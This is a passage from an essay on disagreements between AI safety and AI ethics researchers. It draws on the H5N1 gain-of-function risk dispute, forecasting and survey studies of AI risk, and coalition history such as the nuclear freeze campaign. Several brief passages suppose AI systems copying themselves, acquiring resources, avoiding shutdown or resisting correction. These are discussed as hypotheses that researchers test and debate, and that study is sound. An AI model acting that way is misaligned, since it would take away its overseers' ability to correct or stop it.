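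AI ethics researchers have worked for these companies too. Gebru and Mitchell led a team at Google, and Gebru's dismissal in 2020 gave her greater standing among critics of the industry. People who leave AI companies over safety now gain credibility similarly. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in February 2026 and explained in the *New York Times* why she objected to advertising in ChatGPT. Such people have shown that they will give up a salary for their views, but they lose access to unreleased models and internal discussions, so their knowledge soon goes out of date.

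Company ties are therefore a good reason to ask for independent checks, but not to ignore what somebody says. They matter little when a company researcher publishes a method and outsiders can repeat the experiment on an open model. They matter more when the researcher says that an unreleased model is safe and nobody else may test it, because readers then have only the company's word.

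## Would better evidence end the disagreement?

Outsiders with access to a model can test a company's claims about it, but no test would answer some of the questions that divide AI safety and AI ethics researchers. They disagree about facts, such as how likely an advanced AI system is to escape human control, but also about values, such as how much a small chance of extinction should count compared with a wrongful arrest that has already happened. They also disagree about the burden of proof, meaning who has to produce evidence and what everyone should assume until they do. If nobody can show whether a new model is safe, people who think developers must prove safety will want to delay its release, while people who think critics must prove danger will want to go ahead.

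These disagreements are hard to separate in practice. A dispute over virus research makes it easier, because both sides published their arithmetic.

### Viruses that spread between ferrets

By 2011, H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, probably from infected birds. It did not spread between people, but scientists feared that it might evolve to do so. By then, Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin had each altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which often stand in for people in flu experiments.

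*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) describes the dispute that followed. A US advisory board first recommended that the journals leave out details that could help an attacker. It reversed itself in March 2012, though six of its 18 voting members disagreed about one of the two papers. Meanwhile, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues had agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

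The argument resumed in 2014, after US government laboratories shipped live anthrax bacteria by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. A group of scientists called the Cambridge Working Group said that researchers should curtail the creation of "potential pandemic pathogens" until someone had measured the risks and benefits objectively and compared them with those of safer experiments. Another group, Scientists for Science, whose members included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that research on dangerous pathogens "can be performed safely and is essential". They added that the results of such research are often unexpected, which makes it hard to weigh the benefits against the risks.

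The two groups therefore disagreed about the burden of proof before either had given a numerical estimate. In October 2014 the US government temporarily sided with the Cambridge Working Group. It paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS more harmful or more transmissible in mammals.

### How many deaths to expect

Two supporters of the pause, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the health security specialist Thomas Inglesby, then estimated how many people such research might kill. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), they multiplied the chance that a laboratory would start a pandemic by the number of deaths the pandemic would cause.

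They took the accident rate from US records for 2004 to 2010, which show four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment. That is about 0.2% per laboratory per year. Models of flu gave a 5% to 60% chance that one infected worker would start a global outbreak. Past flu pandemics had infected 24% to 38% of the world's population, which was about 7 billion when they made their estimate. They assumed that 60% of infected people would die in the worst case, which is close to the known rate for H5N1, and 1% if the virus was much weaker.

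| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an infection per laboratory-year | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Chance that it spreads worldwide | 5% | 60% |
| Chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year | 0.01% | 0.12% |
| People infected in the pandemic | 1.7 billion | 2.7 billion |
| Share of them who die | 1% | 60% |
| Deaths in the pandemic | 17 million | 1.6 billion |
| Expected deaths per laboratory-year | about 1,700 | about 1.9 million |

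Lipsitch and Inglesby published slightly different results, 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths, partly because they rounded intermediate figures. They also put the death toll of the smallest pandemic at 2 million, but their own inputs give 17 million, and only 17 million is consistent with their final figure of 2,000 expected deaths.

An expected death toll is an average over many imagined years, nearly all with no deaths and a very few with a catastrophe. Lipsitch and Inglesby called the calculation illustrative and listed reasons it might be wrong in either direction. For example, it might be too high because many of the laboratories that do this work have extra precautions, or too low because some countries have weaker safety standards than the United States.

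### Why Fouchier's figure was 40 million times lower

Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, used Lipsitch and Inglesby's method but adjusted the accident figures to the conditions in the Rotterdam laboratory. He concluded that a worker there would catch the virus and pass it on less than once every 33 billion years, a rate about 40 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's.

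The table breaks down the difference. The objections come mostly from Lipsitch and Inglesby's (2015) *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, published alongside Fouchier's letter.

| Fouchier's adjustment | Divides the risk by | Fouchier's reason | Lipsitch and Inglesby's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count only infections with viruses | 4 | None of the recorded infections involved a virus | A record of zero is compatible with a rate of up to 0.15% |
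| Count workers, then assume ten of them | 3.4 | Ten people have access in Rotterdam, against an average of 34 in the US records | Some people with access spend little time in the laboratory |
| Sealed cabinets, training and work in pairs | 10 | An assumption | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccination | 2.9 | Flu vaccines prevent about 65% of cases | Recorded accident rates already reflect vaccination against many pathogens |
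| Antiviral drugs | 5 | Early treatment prevents about 80% of cases | The drugs may not work on an altered virus |
| Treated workers give off less virus | 100 | An assumption informed by clinical studies | The true figure is probably 5 to 8, if anyone notices the infection |
| Quarantine | 100 | A worker would meet at most one person instead of about 100 | Workers may infect others before anyone detects the accident |
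| The virus suits ferrets better than people | 2 | It spreads less well than pandemic flu even in ferrets | Fouchier had earlier called it extremely dangerous |

The first five adjustments make an infection about 2,000 times less likely, and the last three make its spread about 20,000 times less likely, mostly because of the two factors of 100. Without those two factors, the results would differ by a factor of about 4,000 instead of 40 million.

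Fouchier also thought that the virus would kill far fewer than 60% of the people it infected. This hardly matters to the comparison, because even with Fouchier's higher probability and the worst pandemic in the first table, the expected toll is only about 0.05 deaths per laboratory-year.

Better data could settle part of this dispute. Researchers could measure how much virus vaccinated and treated people give off, or how often laboratories fail to notice an infection. More records would also help. When nobody has seen an event in *n* trials, statisticians usually put the upper limit on its rate at about 3/*n*. With 2,044 trials, this gives the 0.15% in the table, which is hardly lower than the original 0.2%. Confirming Fouchier's rate of one infection in a million years would take millions of laboratory-years without an accident, so accident records alone will never confirm it.

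Until better evidence arrives, researchers have to decide what to assume. Fouchier thought it cautious to guess that the sealed cabinets reduced the risk by a factor of 10. Lipsitch and Inglesby answered that using such a number without data was "inconsistent with the rules of caution" for hazards that could kill millions. They had a good reason to distrust estimates that depend on one laboratory's equipment. In the US accidents of 2014, staff moved dangerous material out of containment because they believed it was harmless, and even the best cabinet cannot protect people in the building where such material is sent. But they agreed that risk estimates should give some credit for extra precautions, and wanted impartial assessors to decide how much.

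They also argued that a lower risk would mean a lower benefit. One purpose of the ferret experiments was to identify mutations that health officials should watch for in wild viruses. Suppose only 25% of the viruses made this way are dangerous to people. The risk falls to a quarter of the original estimate, but three out of four viruses that officials flag for having the same mutations will be harmless.

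Even if both sides agreed on the risk, they would still disagree about values. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of the dispute, traces the critics' position to codes for experiments on human beings, such as the Nuremberg Code. These allow a risky study only if no safer one would bring the same benefit. Lipsitch and co-authors think the principle should also cover research that endangers the public. Someone who values scientific freedom more highly, or expects unplanned discoveries to matter most, might accept the same risk. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that safer research can lead to unplanned discoveries too.

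### What the official assessment settled

During the funding pause, the US government paid the company Gryphon Scientific to assess the risks and benefits. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Gryphon estimated in its April 2016 report that there was a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year that an accident in such research in the United States would cause a global pandemic. Gryphon judged the risk from deliberate misuse to be about as serious.

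Gryphon's range covers the whole country, whereas the earlier estimates were for a single laboratory. If ten American laboratories did such work, Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures would imply a yearly chance of 0.1% to 1.2%. The combined chance for ten laboratories like Fouchier's would be tens of thousands of times lower than the bottom of Gryphon's range. Gryphon's official estimate was therefore lower than the critics' estimate but much closer to theirs than to Fouchier's, although Fouchier had described an unusually careful laboratory.

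The assessment narrowed the factual dispute but did not settle whether the work should continue. Combining the low end of Gryphon's range with the mildest pandemic in Lipsitch and Inglesby's calculation gives an expected toll of about 340 deaths a year. Whether the knowledge justifies that toll depends on how useful it is and who has the right to impose the risk.

The two sides also met and wrote together. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, held two international symposia, in December 2014 and March 2016. Fouchier and Lipsitch were among five scientists who answered the same questions in an article in *Nature Reviews Microbiology*. None of this produced an estimate that both sides accepted. But the symposia, Gryphon's report and public comments contributed to new rules, which the White House issued in January 2017 and the health department adopted that December.

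The rules let funding resume, as Scientists for Science wanted. But they required reviewers outside the funding agency to consider whether the benefits justified the risk and whether a safer method would work equally well, which were the Cambridge Working Group's main concerns. Reviewers also had to consider whether the new pathogen was a credible source of a future pandemic, because making a virus that would never arise outside the laboratory creates a danger without helping anyone prepare for a natural pandemic.

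Epstein reports that only four proposals went through this review in seven years. Reviewers approved two with changes, allowed only the less dangerous part of a third and rejected the fourth. Yet in a survey by other researchers, 63 of 361 biosafety staff said their institutions did work that might create such pathogens. Either many of them misunderstood the definition or the review was missing most of the research, so people who had agreed on a rule still did not know which work it covered.

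### From review to prohibition

The COVID-19 pandemic reopened the argument. The pandemic began in Wuhan, a city with a leading coronavirus laboratory, and Epstein finds no definitive evidence about whether the virus came from the laboratory or from an animal market. At a Senate hearing in July 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that the US government had funded "gain-of-function" research in Wuhan. Anthony Fauci, who headed the agency that had funded the research in question, denied it. Paul meant any work that makes a virus more harmful or infectious, while Fauci meant only work that required the special review. More evidence about the experiments would not have resolved their disagreement, because they defined the term differently.

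In May 2024 the government issued broader rules. Lipsitch gave them an A minus but regretted that the public would not get detailed information about risky projects (Zimmer and Mueller, *New York Times*, 2024). A year later President Trump ordered a stricter policy. The resulting *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* appeared in July 2026 and replaced the 2017 and 2024 rules. The director of the National Institutes of Health presented it as the first explicit prohibition of its kind (NIH, *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026).

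The policy bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society by producing any of seven results, such as making a pathogen more transmissible, changing which species it can infect or recreating an extinct pathogen. Research that only might produce such a result needs approval from an independent review body. The ferret experiments would almost certainly have been ineligible for this funding.

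Even this ban leaves room for judgement, since reviewers are instructed in a footnote to weigh possible benefits for vaccines and treatments against possible harm. In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, Reardon (2026) reports that Lipsitch, who had once called for an end to such research, said the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought the government intended the policy to discourage infectious disease research in general. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology also objected, and wanted the government to invest in safer facilities and training instead.

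After twelve years, the critics had obtained a stricter rule than they asked for in 2014 without persuading their opponents. A pandemic of uncertain origin and a change of president seem to have contributed more to the ban than any new measurement of laboratory risk did.

### When opponents study each other's arguments

In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether discussion and evidence bring people closer together on AI. It organised an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, published in 2024, describes 22 participants. Those worried about AI were specialists, and most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

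A group worried about AI and a group of sceptics read each other's arguments, discussed them for weeks and estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, which left the two groups still far apart.

The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that the answer could be expected to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

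The journalist Dylan Matthews pointed out that a lack of information cannot explain a disagreement that survives so much reading and discussion. Much of the disagreement was about who had the burden of proof. The sceptics considered human extinction within a century an extraordinary claim that needed strong evidence. The worried participants thought it dangerous to build machines more capable than people unless someone could show how to control them.

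But the groups were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights this agreement. Many of the sceptics evidently accepted that AI could become dangerous but doubted that it would happen soon. Faster progress ought to matter to them, and the participants answered only weeks after GPT-4 was released. Their estimates are now useful mainly for showing how little people changed their minds under good conditions for discussion.

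### What AI experts have heard of

Better information may do more to reduce disagreement when people have not heard the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, and published estimates range from effectively zero (LeCun) to 99% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). Only 21% of the experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek resources and resist being switched off. The experts least familiar with such ideas were also the least worried about catastrophe.

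This does not show that learning the ideas makes people worry. Someone who already fears AI has more reason to read about them, and a sceptic may stop reading early. The adversarial collaboration suggests that exposure to the ideas has only a small effect, at least among people who volunteer to discuss the subject at length.

Field's experts formed two clusters. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) summarises them as those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent. The disagreement is partly factual, since a system that resists correction would be evidence against the first view. But 78% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so many who saw AI as a tool must have thought the danger worth studying.

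The wording of a survey can also hide disagreement. In a later Forecasting Research Institute survey, experts had to choose between slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by the end of 2030. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that respondents could not reject all three. Someone who expected less progress than the slow scenario described would have had to pick an answer they did not believe.

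Neither the adversarial collaboration nor Field's survey sampled AI ethics researchers as a group. Some may have taken part in Field's survey as AI experts, but its two clusters do not correspond to AI safety and AI ethics, because a person who sees AI as a tool can work on safety and a person who fears losing control of it can work on discrimination.

### Whether the advances of 2026 changed minds

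AI systems became much more capable in 2026, which bears on the factual claim, made by several critics of AI safety, that the technology is mostly hype. The critics who have spoken publicly show little sign of changing their minds. Bender, Hanna and Gebru kept to their earlier objections that year, and Bender and Hanna responded to a sharp rise in scores on a programming test by questioning the test.

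All three are among the field's best-known critics and have published books and papers defending their position, so their views are a poor guide to what other AI ethics researchers think. Bender also spoke before some of the year's largest advances.

Their responses do show which parts of their case depend on capability. If models can reason, Bender and Hanna should give up the Magic 8 Ball comparison. But Gebru's objection about testing would still apply, since a more capable system with more uses might be harder to test. The argument about companies' responsibility would also be unaffected. An AI ethics researcher could accept every result from 2026 and still want to spend the next grant on studying wrongful arrests, because that choice also depends on values.

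The AI safety and AI ethics communities may disagree less about who bears the burden of proof than the virologists did. Many people in both would require a company to show that a product is safe before selling it. AI safety researchers want the same rule for extinction risk, but some AI ethics researchers expect the people warning of it to provide the evidence.

### Conservationists

A public quarrel can also make a community look more divided than it is. Conservationists have argued bitterly over whether to protect nature for its own sake or for people's benefit, and over how closely to work with business. *The global conservation movement is diverse but not divided* (Sandbrook et al., 2019) reports a survey of 9,264 conservationists from 149 countries, and describes the public debate as polarised, acrimonious and dominated by an unrepresentative group of people.

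The conservationists surveyed held a wide range of views, but they agreed on many central questions and did not fall into separate camps, as a summary of the survey explains. Their views varied along three independent dimensions, so a person's position on one did not predict their position on the others. But women and people from Africa and South America leaned towards conservation that benefits local communities, while men and North Americans leaned towards a science-led approach, according to the University of Leeds' *Conservationists share core aims, but major rifts remain* (2019). The sample overrepresented Europeans and North Americans, so it may understate the disagreement worldwide.

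AI safety and AI ethics could turn out to be similar, with a few prominent people doing most of the quarrelling. The large share of authors who publish on both subjects is consistent with this, but the two clusters among Field's experts are evidence against it. A survey that put the same questions to both communities would show whether it is true, and would cost very little compared with what either community spends on research.

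## Can groups form a coalition without agreeing on the problem?

Legislators are already voting on AI bills, so organisations from the AI safety and AI ethics communities have to decide whether to support those bills together while they still disagree about the risk of extinction and about who is to blame for AI's harms. Sociologists have studied similar decisions in many earlier movements, and most have found that compatible beliefs make a coalition much more likely. But some coalitions have united groups with very different accounts of the problem.

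### What brings organisations together

The review *Social movement coalitions* (Van Dyke and Amos, 2017) identifies five factors that affect whether a coalition forms: social ties, the structure of the organisations, their beliefs and identity, the political environment, and resources.

Coalitions often start with people who already know activists on both sides. Van Dyke and Amos write that the importance of these bridge-builders "cannot be overstated". When American groups formed Win Without War to oppose the war in Iraq, past collaborations and the contacts of five activists explained which organisations joined. Striking day-care workers in Berlin had no such contacts. Feminist groups might have supported them, but were busy with other issues and had nobody close enough to the strikers to argue their case.

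Organisations with broad goals join coalitions more readily than single-issue ones. A clear division of labour also helps, because the organisation can send one person to meet possible partners. Groups that make every decision collectively find it harder to join coalitions. By this reasoning, a civil rights organisation with a technology department should be an easier partner than a campaign concerned only with extinction risk.

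Groups that want the same thing may still hold other beliefs that keep them apart. In the early 1970s many American women's organisations failed to form coalitions across racial lines because they believed people should campaign only on issues that affected them directly. But groups can adapt. American suffragists and the Woman's Christian Temperance Union (WCTU), which campaigned against alcohol, at first disagreed about the proper roles of men and women. They began to work together after the suffragists changed their rhetoric to emphasise that women had special knowledge that politics needed.

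Groups can set aside some differences when they face a common threat. In Cleveland, chapters of the National Organization for Women had divided along class lines, but they united when anti-abortion campaigners tried to close local clinics. An opportunity, such as a chance to change a law, can have the same effect. The structure of government can also keep groups apart. The US government handles labour and the environment as separate areas of policy, which discourages unions and environmental groups from cooperating even on issues that concern both. A legislature that sent catastrophic risk to its national security committee and discrimination to its civil rights committee might divide the two AI communities in the same way.

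Shortages give groups a reason to pool their resources but leave them little to contribute, so coalitions are more likely when money and staff are plentiful. Partners can also contribute different resources. Korean immigrants and African Americans formed a coalition in Los Angeles partly because the immigrants had more money and the African Americans had more organising experience and contacts. A large gap in wealth is riskier for the poorer side. The Ogoni people of the Niger Delta, for example, mainly wanted indigenous rights and autonomy, but they emphasised pollution and economic exploitation to win the support of organisations such as Greenpeace and Amnesty International.

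Almost any coalition will have at least one of these five factors, so the list does not predict much by itself. It would be more useful to know which factors matter most and in what combinations.

### How much agreement a coalition needs

In 2010, Holly McCammon and Nella Van Dyke compared published case studies to try to find out whether groups can form a coalition without agreeing on the problem. They recorded whether each case had compatible beliefs, political threats, political opportunities, earlier social ties and plentiful resources, and whether a coalition had formed. They then used qualitative comparative analysis to look for combinations of these conditions that reliably went with a coalition. For example, if three cases combined compatible beliefs with plentiful resources, and all three produced coalitions, that combination would count as sufficient for a coalition to form.

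Van Dyke and Amos report that compatible beliefs were sometimes enough on their own for a coalition, and that they often coincided with plentiful resources. Whittier, in *Rethinking Coalitions*, describes the same results and adds that a coalition required either compatible beliefs or a threat to the groups' goals. But a threat did not unite groups whose beliefs were very different. If this holds for AI, a shared threat could bring together organisations that disagree about priorities, but not organisations that regard each other's whole outlook as dangerous.

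The evidence for this is fairly thin. The data set contains 24 observations, according to *McCammonVanDyke* (2017), a documentation page for statistical software. Five conditions that can each be present or absent make 32 combinations, so at least eight never occurred in the data. Any conclusion about the missing combinations depends on the analyst's assumptions. Sociologists also tend to write about coalitions that formed, since those that never formed leave little to study.

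In *Crossing movement boundaries*, Van Dyke (2003) analysed 2,644 protest events held by left-leaning American students between 1930 and 1990. Local threats tended to unite groups within one movement, while threats to many kinds of people tended to unite groups from different movements. Organisations that worked on several issues, such as Students for a Democratic Society, also helped to build broad coalitions. However, joining a single march commits a group to much less than a long campaign does, and left-leaning students presumably already agreed on a good deal.

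The American campaign for pure food suggests that coalition partners don't need similar beliefs. In *Frame Brokerage in the Pure Food Movement, 1879–1906*, Haydu (2012) found that the campaign's member groups defined the problem differently. The Farmers' Alliance in the West blamed big business in the East. The WCTU argued that impure food gave people diseased appetites, which led them to drink. The National Consumers' League said that women had to take up the issue because they protected the household.

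Haydu concluded that these differences "helped make a broader coalition possible", because each organisation could recruit people the others' arguments would not have reached. Women's groups did much of the work of reframing the issue for different audiences. They presented food safety as a mother's concern, which brought the campaign new supporters and tactics. Congress passed the Food and Drugs Act in 1906.

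Other historians describe a less harmonious campaign. James Harvey Young recounts disputes between farming and business groups, which wanted an advantage over their competitors, and consumer advocates, who wanted honest trade and better public health. Law and Libecap (2004), in *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform*, argue that rival interests long prevented an effective coalition. The law did take 27 years to pass, counting from where Haydu's account begins.

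The two accounts are compatible if conflicting interests hinder a coalition more than differing reasons do. The WCTU lost nothing when farmers supported pure food out of dislike for eastern companies. But restrictions on margarine helped dairy farmers and hurt margarine makers, so no wording could suit both. For an AI audit law, the groups' reasons for wanting audits should matter less than which systems the law would cover.

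Van Dyke and Amos suggest another way to reconcile Haydu's findings with the rest of the research. They think partners need to agree on more when they work together more closely. Groups that merely back the same measure can each address their own members in their own terms, but groups that attend the same meetings and plan joint events must settle on a strategy and a message. A formal anti-war coalition in the Netherlands, for instance, had conflicts over strategy and framing that made it harder to mobilise people.

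This explanation fits the cases, but cause and effect may partly run the other way. Groups that disagree are likely to choose loose alliances, so the survival of those alliances does not prove that looseness made cooperation possible. The nuclear freeze campaign is a better test because groups with serious disagreements tried to run it together at the national level.

### Arms control or disarmament

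In the 1970s, Americans who worried about nuclear war divided roughly into arms-control experts and disarmament activists. The experts accepted that the United States and the Soviet Union would keep nuclear weapons, and tried to make war less likely by negotiating limits on them. The activists, many of them pacifists, wanted to abolish the weapons, and suspected that arms control made the arms race look respectable.

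Meyer's *How to Save the World* partly supports the activists' suspicion. After a 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, the number of tests rose because governments moved them underground. The experts could answer that the treaty had greatly reduced radioactive fallout, and that activists who asked for complete disarmament had won nothing comparable.

They also disagreed about who was qualified to speak. Meyer quotes the newspaper columnist Russell Baker, who complained in 1982 that the country treated a small group of strategists as "a kind of secular priesthood". Baker thought the public should be as sceptical of them as of economists.

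In 1979, the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, a treaty to limit their long-range nuclear weapons. Conservatives in the Senate resisted it, while many who wanted disarmament thought it did too little. In January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Carter withdrew the treaty from the Senate. Meyer argues that experts usually appeal to the public when they are losing inside government, and that nuclear protest tends to grow at such times. The loss of SALT II gave the arms-control experts a reason to look for new allies.

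### Forsberg's proposal

Randall Forsberg was well placed to connect the two sides. She had worked at a peace research institute in Stockholm and, according to Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable*, was studying for a doctorate in military policy and arms control at MIT. She also spoke at activists' meetings. In a 1987 interview (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Randall Forsberg*), she called SALT II relatively weak because it did not eliminate any new weapons. But she was also frustrated that the peace movement was dividing its energies, according to the Arms Control Association.

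In 1979 Forsberg spoke to the Mobilization for Survival, a large coalition of anti-nuclear groups. Many activists wanted the United States to stop building weapons whatever the Soviet Union did. Forsberg advised them to demand that both countries stop. *Framing Matters* (Common Dreams, 2012) quotes her as telling them that if they made this demand, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you".

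Peace group leaders asked Forsberg for a written proposal. She wrote the four-page *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*, which asked the United States and the Soviet Union to freeze the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, she circulated drafts among leading activists before her institute and three religious or pacifist organisations published it in April 1980. Many of the people who would have to campaign for the proposal had therefore commented on it before the public saw it.

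The freeze appealed to the two sides for different reasons. Arms control advocates could support it because the two countries would negotiate it, each could check that the other was complying, and neither would fall behind. Pacifists could support it because it would stop every new weapon and could lead to deep cuts. It was what Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement, since nobody had to say whether a world with a stable number of nuclear weapons was acceptable.

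The proposal also answered the usual objection to the peace movement. Meyer writes that governments had defeated earlier campaigns by replacing people's fear of nuclear war with fear of nuclear-armed opponents. A voter who distrusted the Soviet Union could still support a freeze that applied to both countries. Forsberg told Time that the goal had to be "simple, effective and bilateral in order to involve people".

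Some experts still objected that a complete freeze would be too difficult to verify, or that it would stop the United States from replacing vulnerable weapons with ones an enemy could not easily destroy. The freeze campaign united many arms-control supporters and disarmament activists without ending the dispute between their fields.

### From town votes to Congress

The proposal attracted little attention at first. But in November 1980, voters in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts approved it, with majorities in 59 of their 62 towns. Ronald Reagan won the presidency the same day. His administration soon announced that the United States should be able to "prevail" in a nuclear war, which frightened people who had thought little about nuclear weapons before.

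The campaign grew quickly after that. According to History News Network (2010), nearly all peace groups supported it, as did mainstream religious, professional and labour organisations. The National Academies noted that within a few years the freeze was at the forefront of public debate about controlling the superpowers' weapons. On 12 June 1982, during a United Nations session on disarmament, as many as a million people marched to Central Park in New York, in the largest political demonstration in American history up to that time. The freeze was on the ballot in ten states that autumn, and voters approved it in all but Arizona.

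The leaders of the June rally had quarrelled throughout the preparations. Kretschmer's *Conflict and Factionalism in Peace Movements* reports that some wanted a narrow message about the freeze, while others called the rally a golden opportunity to connect nuclear weapons with many other injustices. Patrick Lacefield, who was active in several of the groups, thought a coalition could include people with different views on Cuba, abortion and military spending but could not campaign effectively on all those subjects. The size of the crowd suggests that most attendees either did not know about the quarrel or did not care.

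Opponents of the Iraq war had a similar argument twenty years later. United for Peace and Justice wanted to focus on ending the war because more organisations agreed about that than about anything else, whereas its rival ANSWER took on many causes. Inside Higher Ed reports that the two organised some protests together between 2003 and 2005, despite their long hostility to each other.

Congress was harder to persuade than the voters. The House defeated a freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982. In May 1983 it passed one by 278 to 149, but only after opponents had weakened it over weeks of debate. The resolution was not binding, and under one amendment a freeze would lapse unless arms reductions followed within a set time. Later that month the House voted to release money for the MX, a new missile that a freeze would have stopped. The Senate rejected the freeze that October.

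The simple demand that held the coalition together also made this possible. Members of Congress could tell voters they supported a freeze without agreeing on when it would begin or which weapons programme to cancel. Meyer observes that popular campaigns often falter when they have to work out the details of a big demand. An AI coalition that asked only for "independent audits" would run the same risk, because a legislator could vote for audits and then exclude the systems one partner most wanted audited.

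### Why the freeze movement declined

Meyer thinks movements lose support when governments appear able to manage the problem that alarmed people. Reagan started saying that nobody could win a nuclear war, and his administration returned to arms control. In Meyer's view, the movement's pressure produced these changes, but they also gave people less reason to march. Meanwhile, military spending rose and NATO placed new nuclear missiles in Europe. Walter Mondale, who had endorsed the freeze, lost 49 of the 50 states in the 1984 presidential election.

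The campaign's moderates and radicals also moved apart. The moderates kept to polite lobbying for small cuts in weapons spending because they did not want to lose their friends in Congress. The radicals wanted to change how the country prepared for war, and some broke into secure areas to pour their own blood on weapons. Kretschmer reports that progress stalled and distrust grew as the two sides struggled for control of the movement.

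In 1987 the Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign merged with SANE, an older organisation that had led the mainstream protests against nuclear testing in the 1950s. SANE had a strong national office, and the freeze campaign had many local groups. Neither kept a separate identity in the new organisation, SANE/FREEZE, so it was no longer a coalition.

The United States and the Soviet Union never adopted the freeze, but Meyer gives the movement some credit for the revival of arms control, which may have helped Mikhail Gorbachev pursue the reforms that ended the Cold War. Many other things contributed to those reforms, so nobody can say how much difference the movement made. It is clearer that one demand brought together people who disagreed about the purpose of nuclear policy, nationally and for several years.

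### What the disarmament groups fought about

Local groups spent much of those years arguing. Robert Benford studied those in Austin, Texas, in *Frame Disputes within the Nuclear Disarmament Movement* (1993). According to Kretschmer, the study found that factionalism became inevitable once groups ranged from moderate to radical in how they framed the main issues. Groups at the two extremes had the most conflict, both internally and with other groups, and eventually fell apart when they could not resolve it.

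Some of this conflict came from the movement's disagreements about what caused the nuclear danger. But activists who agreed on the cause and the remedy could still argue about how to present their case, because a message that inspired committed pacifists might put off a churchgoer who had never been to a protest.

The study covers only one city, but it suggests that an AI coalition should expect arguments within each community as well as between the two, particularly if it includes the most committed people from both. The partners should decide in advance how to handle these arguments.

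Frame disputes can do good as well as harm. Kretschmer argues that conflict is probably inevitable in a growing movement, because new members bring new ideas about what it should do. When a dispute splits a group, the new group may attract people who would never have joined the old one.

Groups can also agree to specialise. In the 1950s, leaders of the test-ban movement arranged for SANE to work through ordinary politics while the Committee for Non-Violent Action used direct protest. The two organisations competed less, and neither had to defend the other's methods.

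Radicals can also help moderates unintentionally by making moderate demands look reasonable, which sociologists call the radical flank effect. Kretschmer cites the civil rights movement, in which the rise of Black Power groups in the 1960s led powerful white people to support more moderate organisations. A campaign to ban superintelligence might similarly make compulsory audits look like a compromise. But Meyer warns that disruptive tactics and utopian demands can also turn legislators and the public against a movement, so neither AI community can count on the effect.

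### Opponents who share a goal

Some people who want the same law do not want to be allies. Whittier argues that sociologists apply the word "coalition" too freely to such cases, and proposes classifying them by whether the two movements have compatible beliefs and how they interact.

| How the movements interact | Compatible beliefs and identity | Neutral | Opposed beliefs or identity |
|---|---|---|---|
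| They work towards a shared goal | Coalition | Pragmatic coalition | Collaborative adversaries |
| They have no direct contact | Influence without joint action | Disengaged | Détente |
| They work against each other | Competitors for the same supporters | Pragmatic opponents | Opposing movements |

Collaborative adversaries cooperate on one issue while remaining opponents on most others. Whittier's example is the campaign against pornography in the United States in the 1980s. Whittier found that the feminist and religious conservative movements had little direct contact, although many writers have called the campaign a coalition between them. The feminists believed that pornography encouraged violence against women and kept them subordinate, while the conservatives believed that it undermined marriage and sexual morality.

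In 1983 the feminists Catharine MacKinnon and Andrea Dworkin wrote a model local law that defined pornography as a violation of women's civil rights, so that women could sue the people who made or sold it. Local feminists campaigned for the law in Minneapolis, with almost no conservative involvement. The council passed it, but the mayor vetoed it. In Indianapolis, MacKinnon was the only feminist involved. She worked mostly behind the scenes with Beulah Coughenour, a Republican councilwoman who opposed feminism. Conservative organisations filled the council meeting before a crucial vote. The council passed the law, but the courts struck it down.

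Both women took a personal risk. Coughenour told a journalist that working with radical feminists was "very dangerous", and other feminists criticised MacKinnon for working with a conservative. Collaborative adversaries can face accusations of betrayal from their own side, whereas members of an ordinary coalition may argue about tactics or money.

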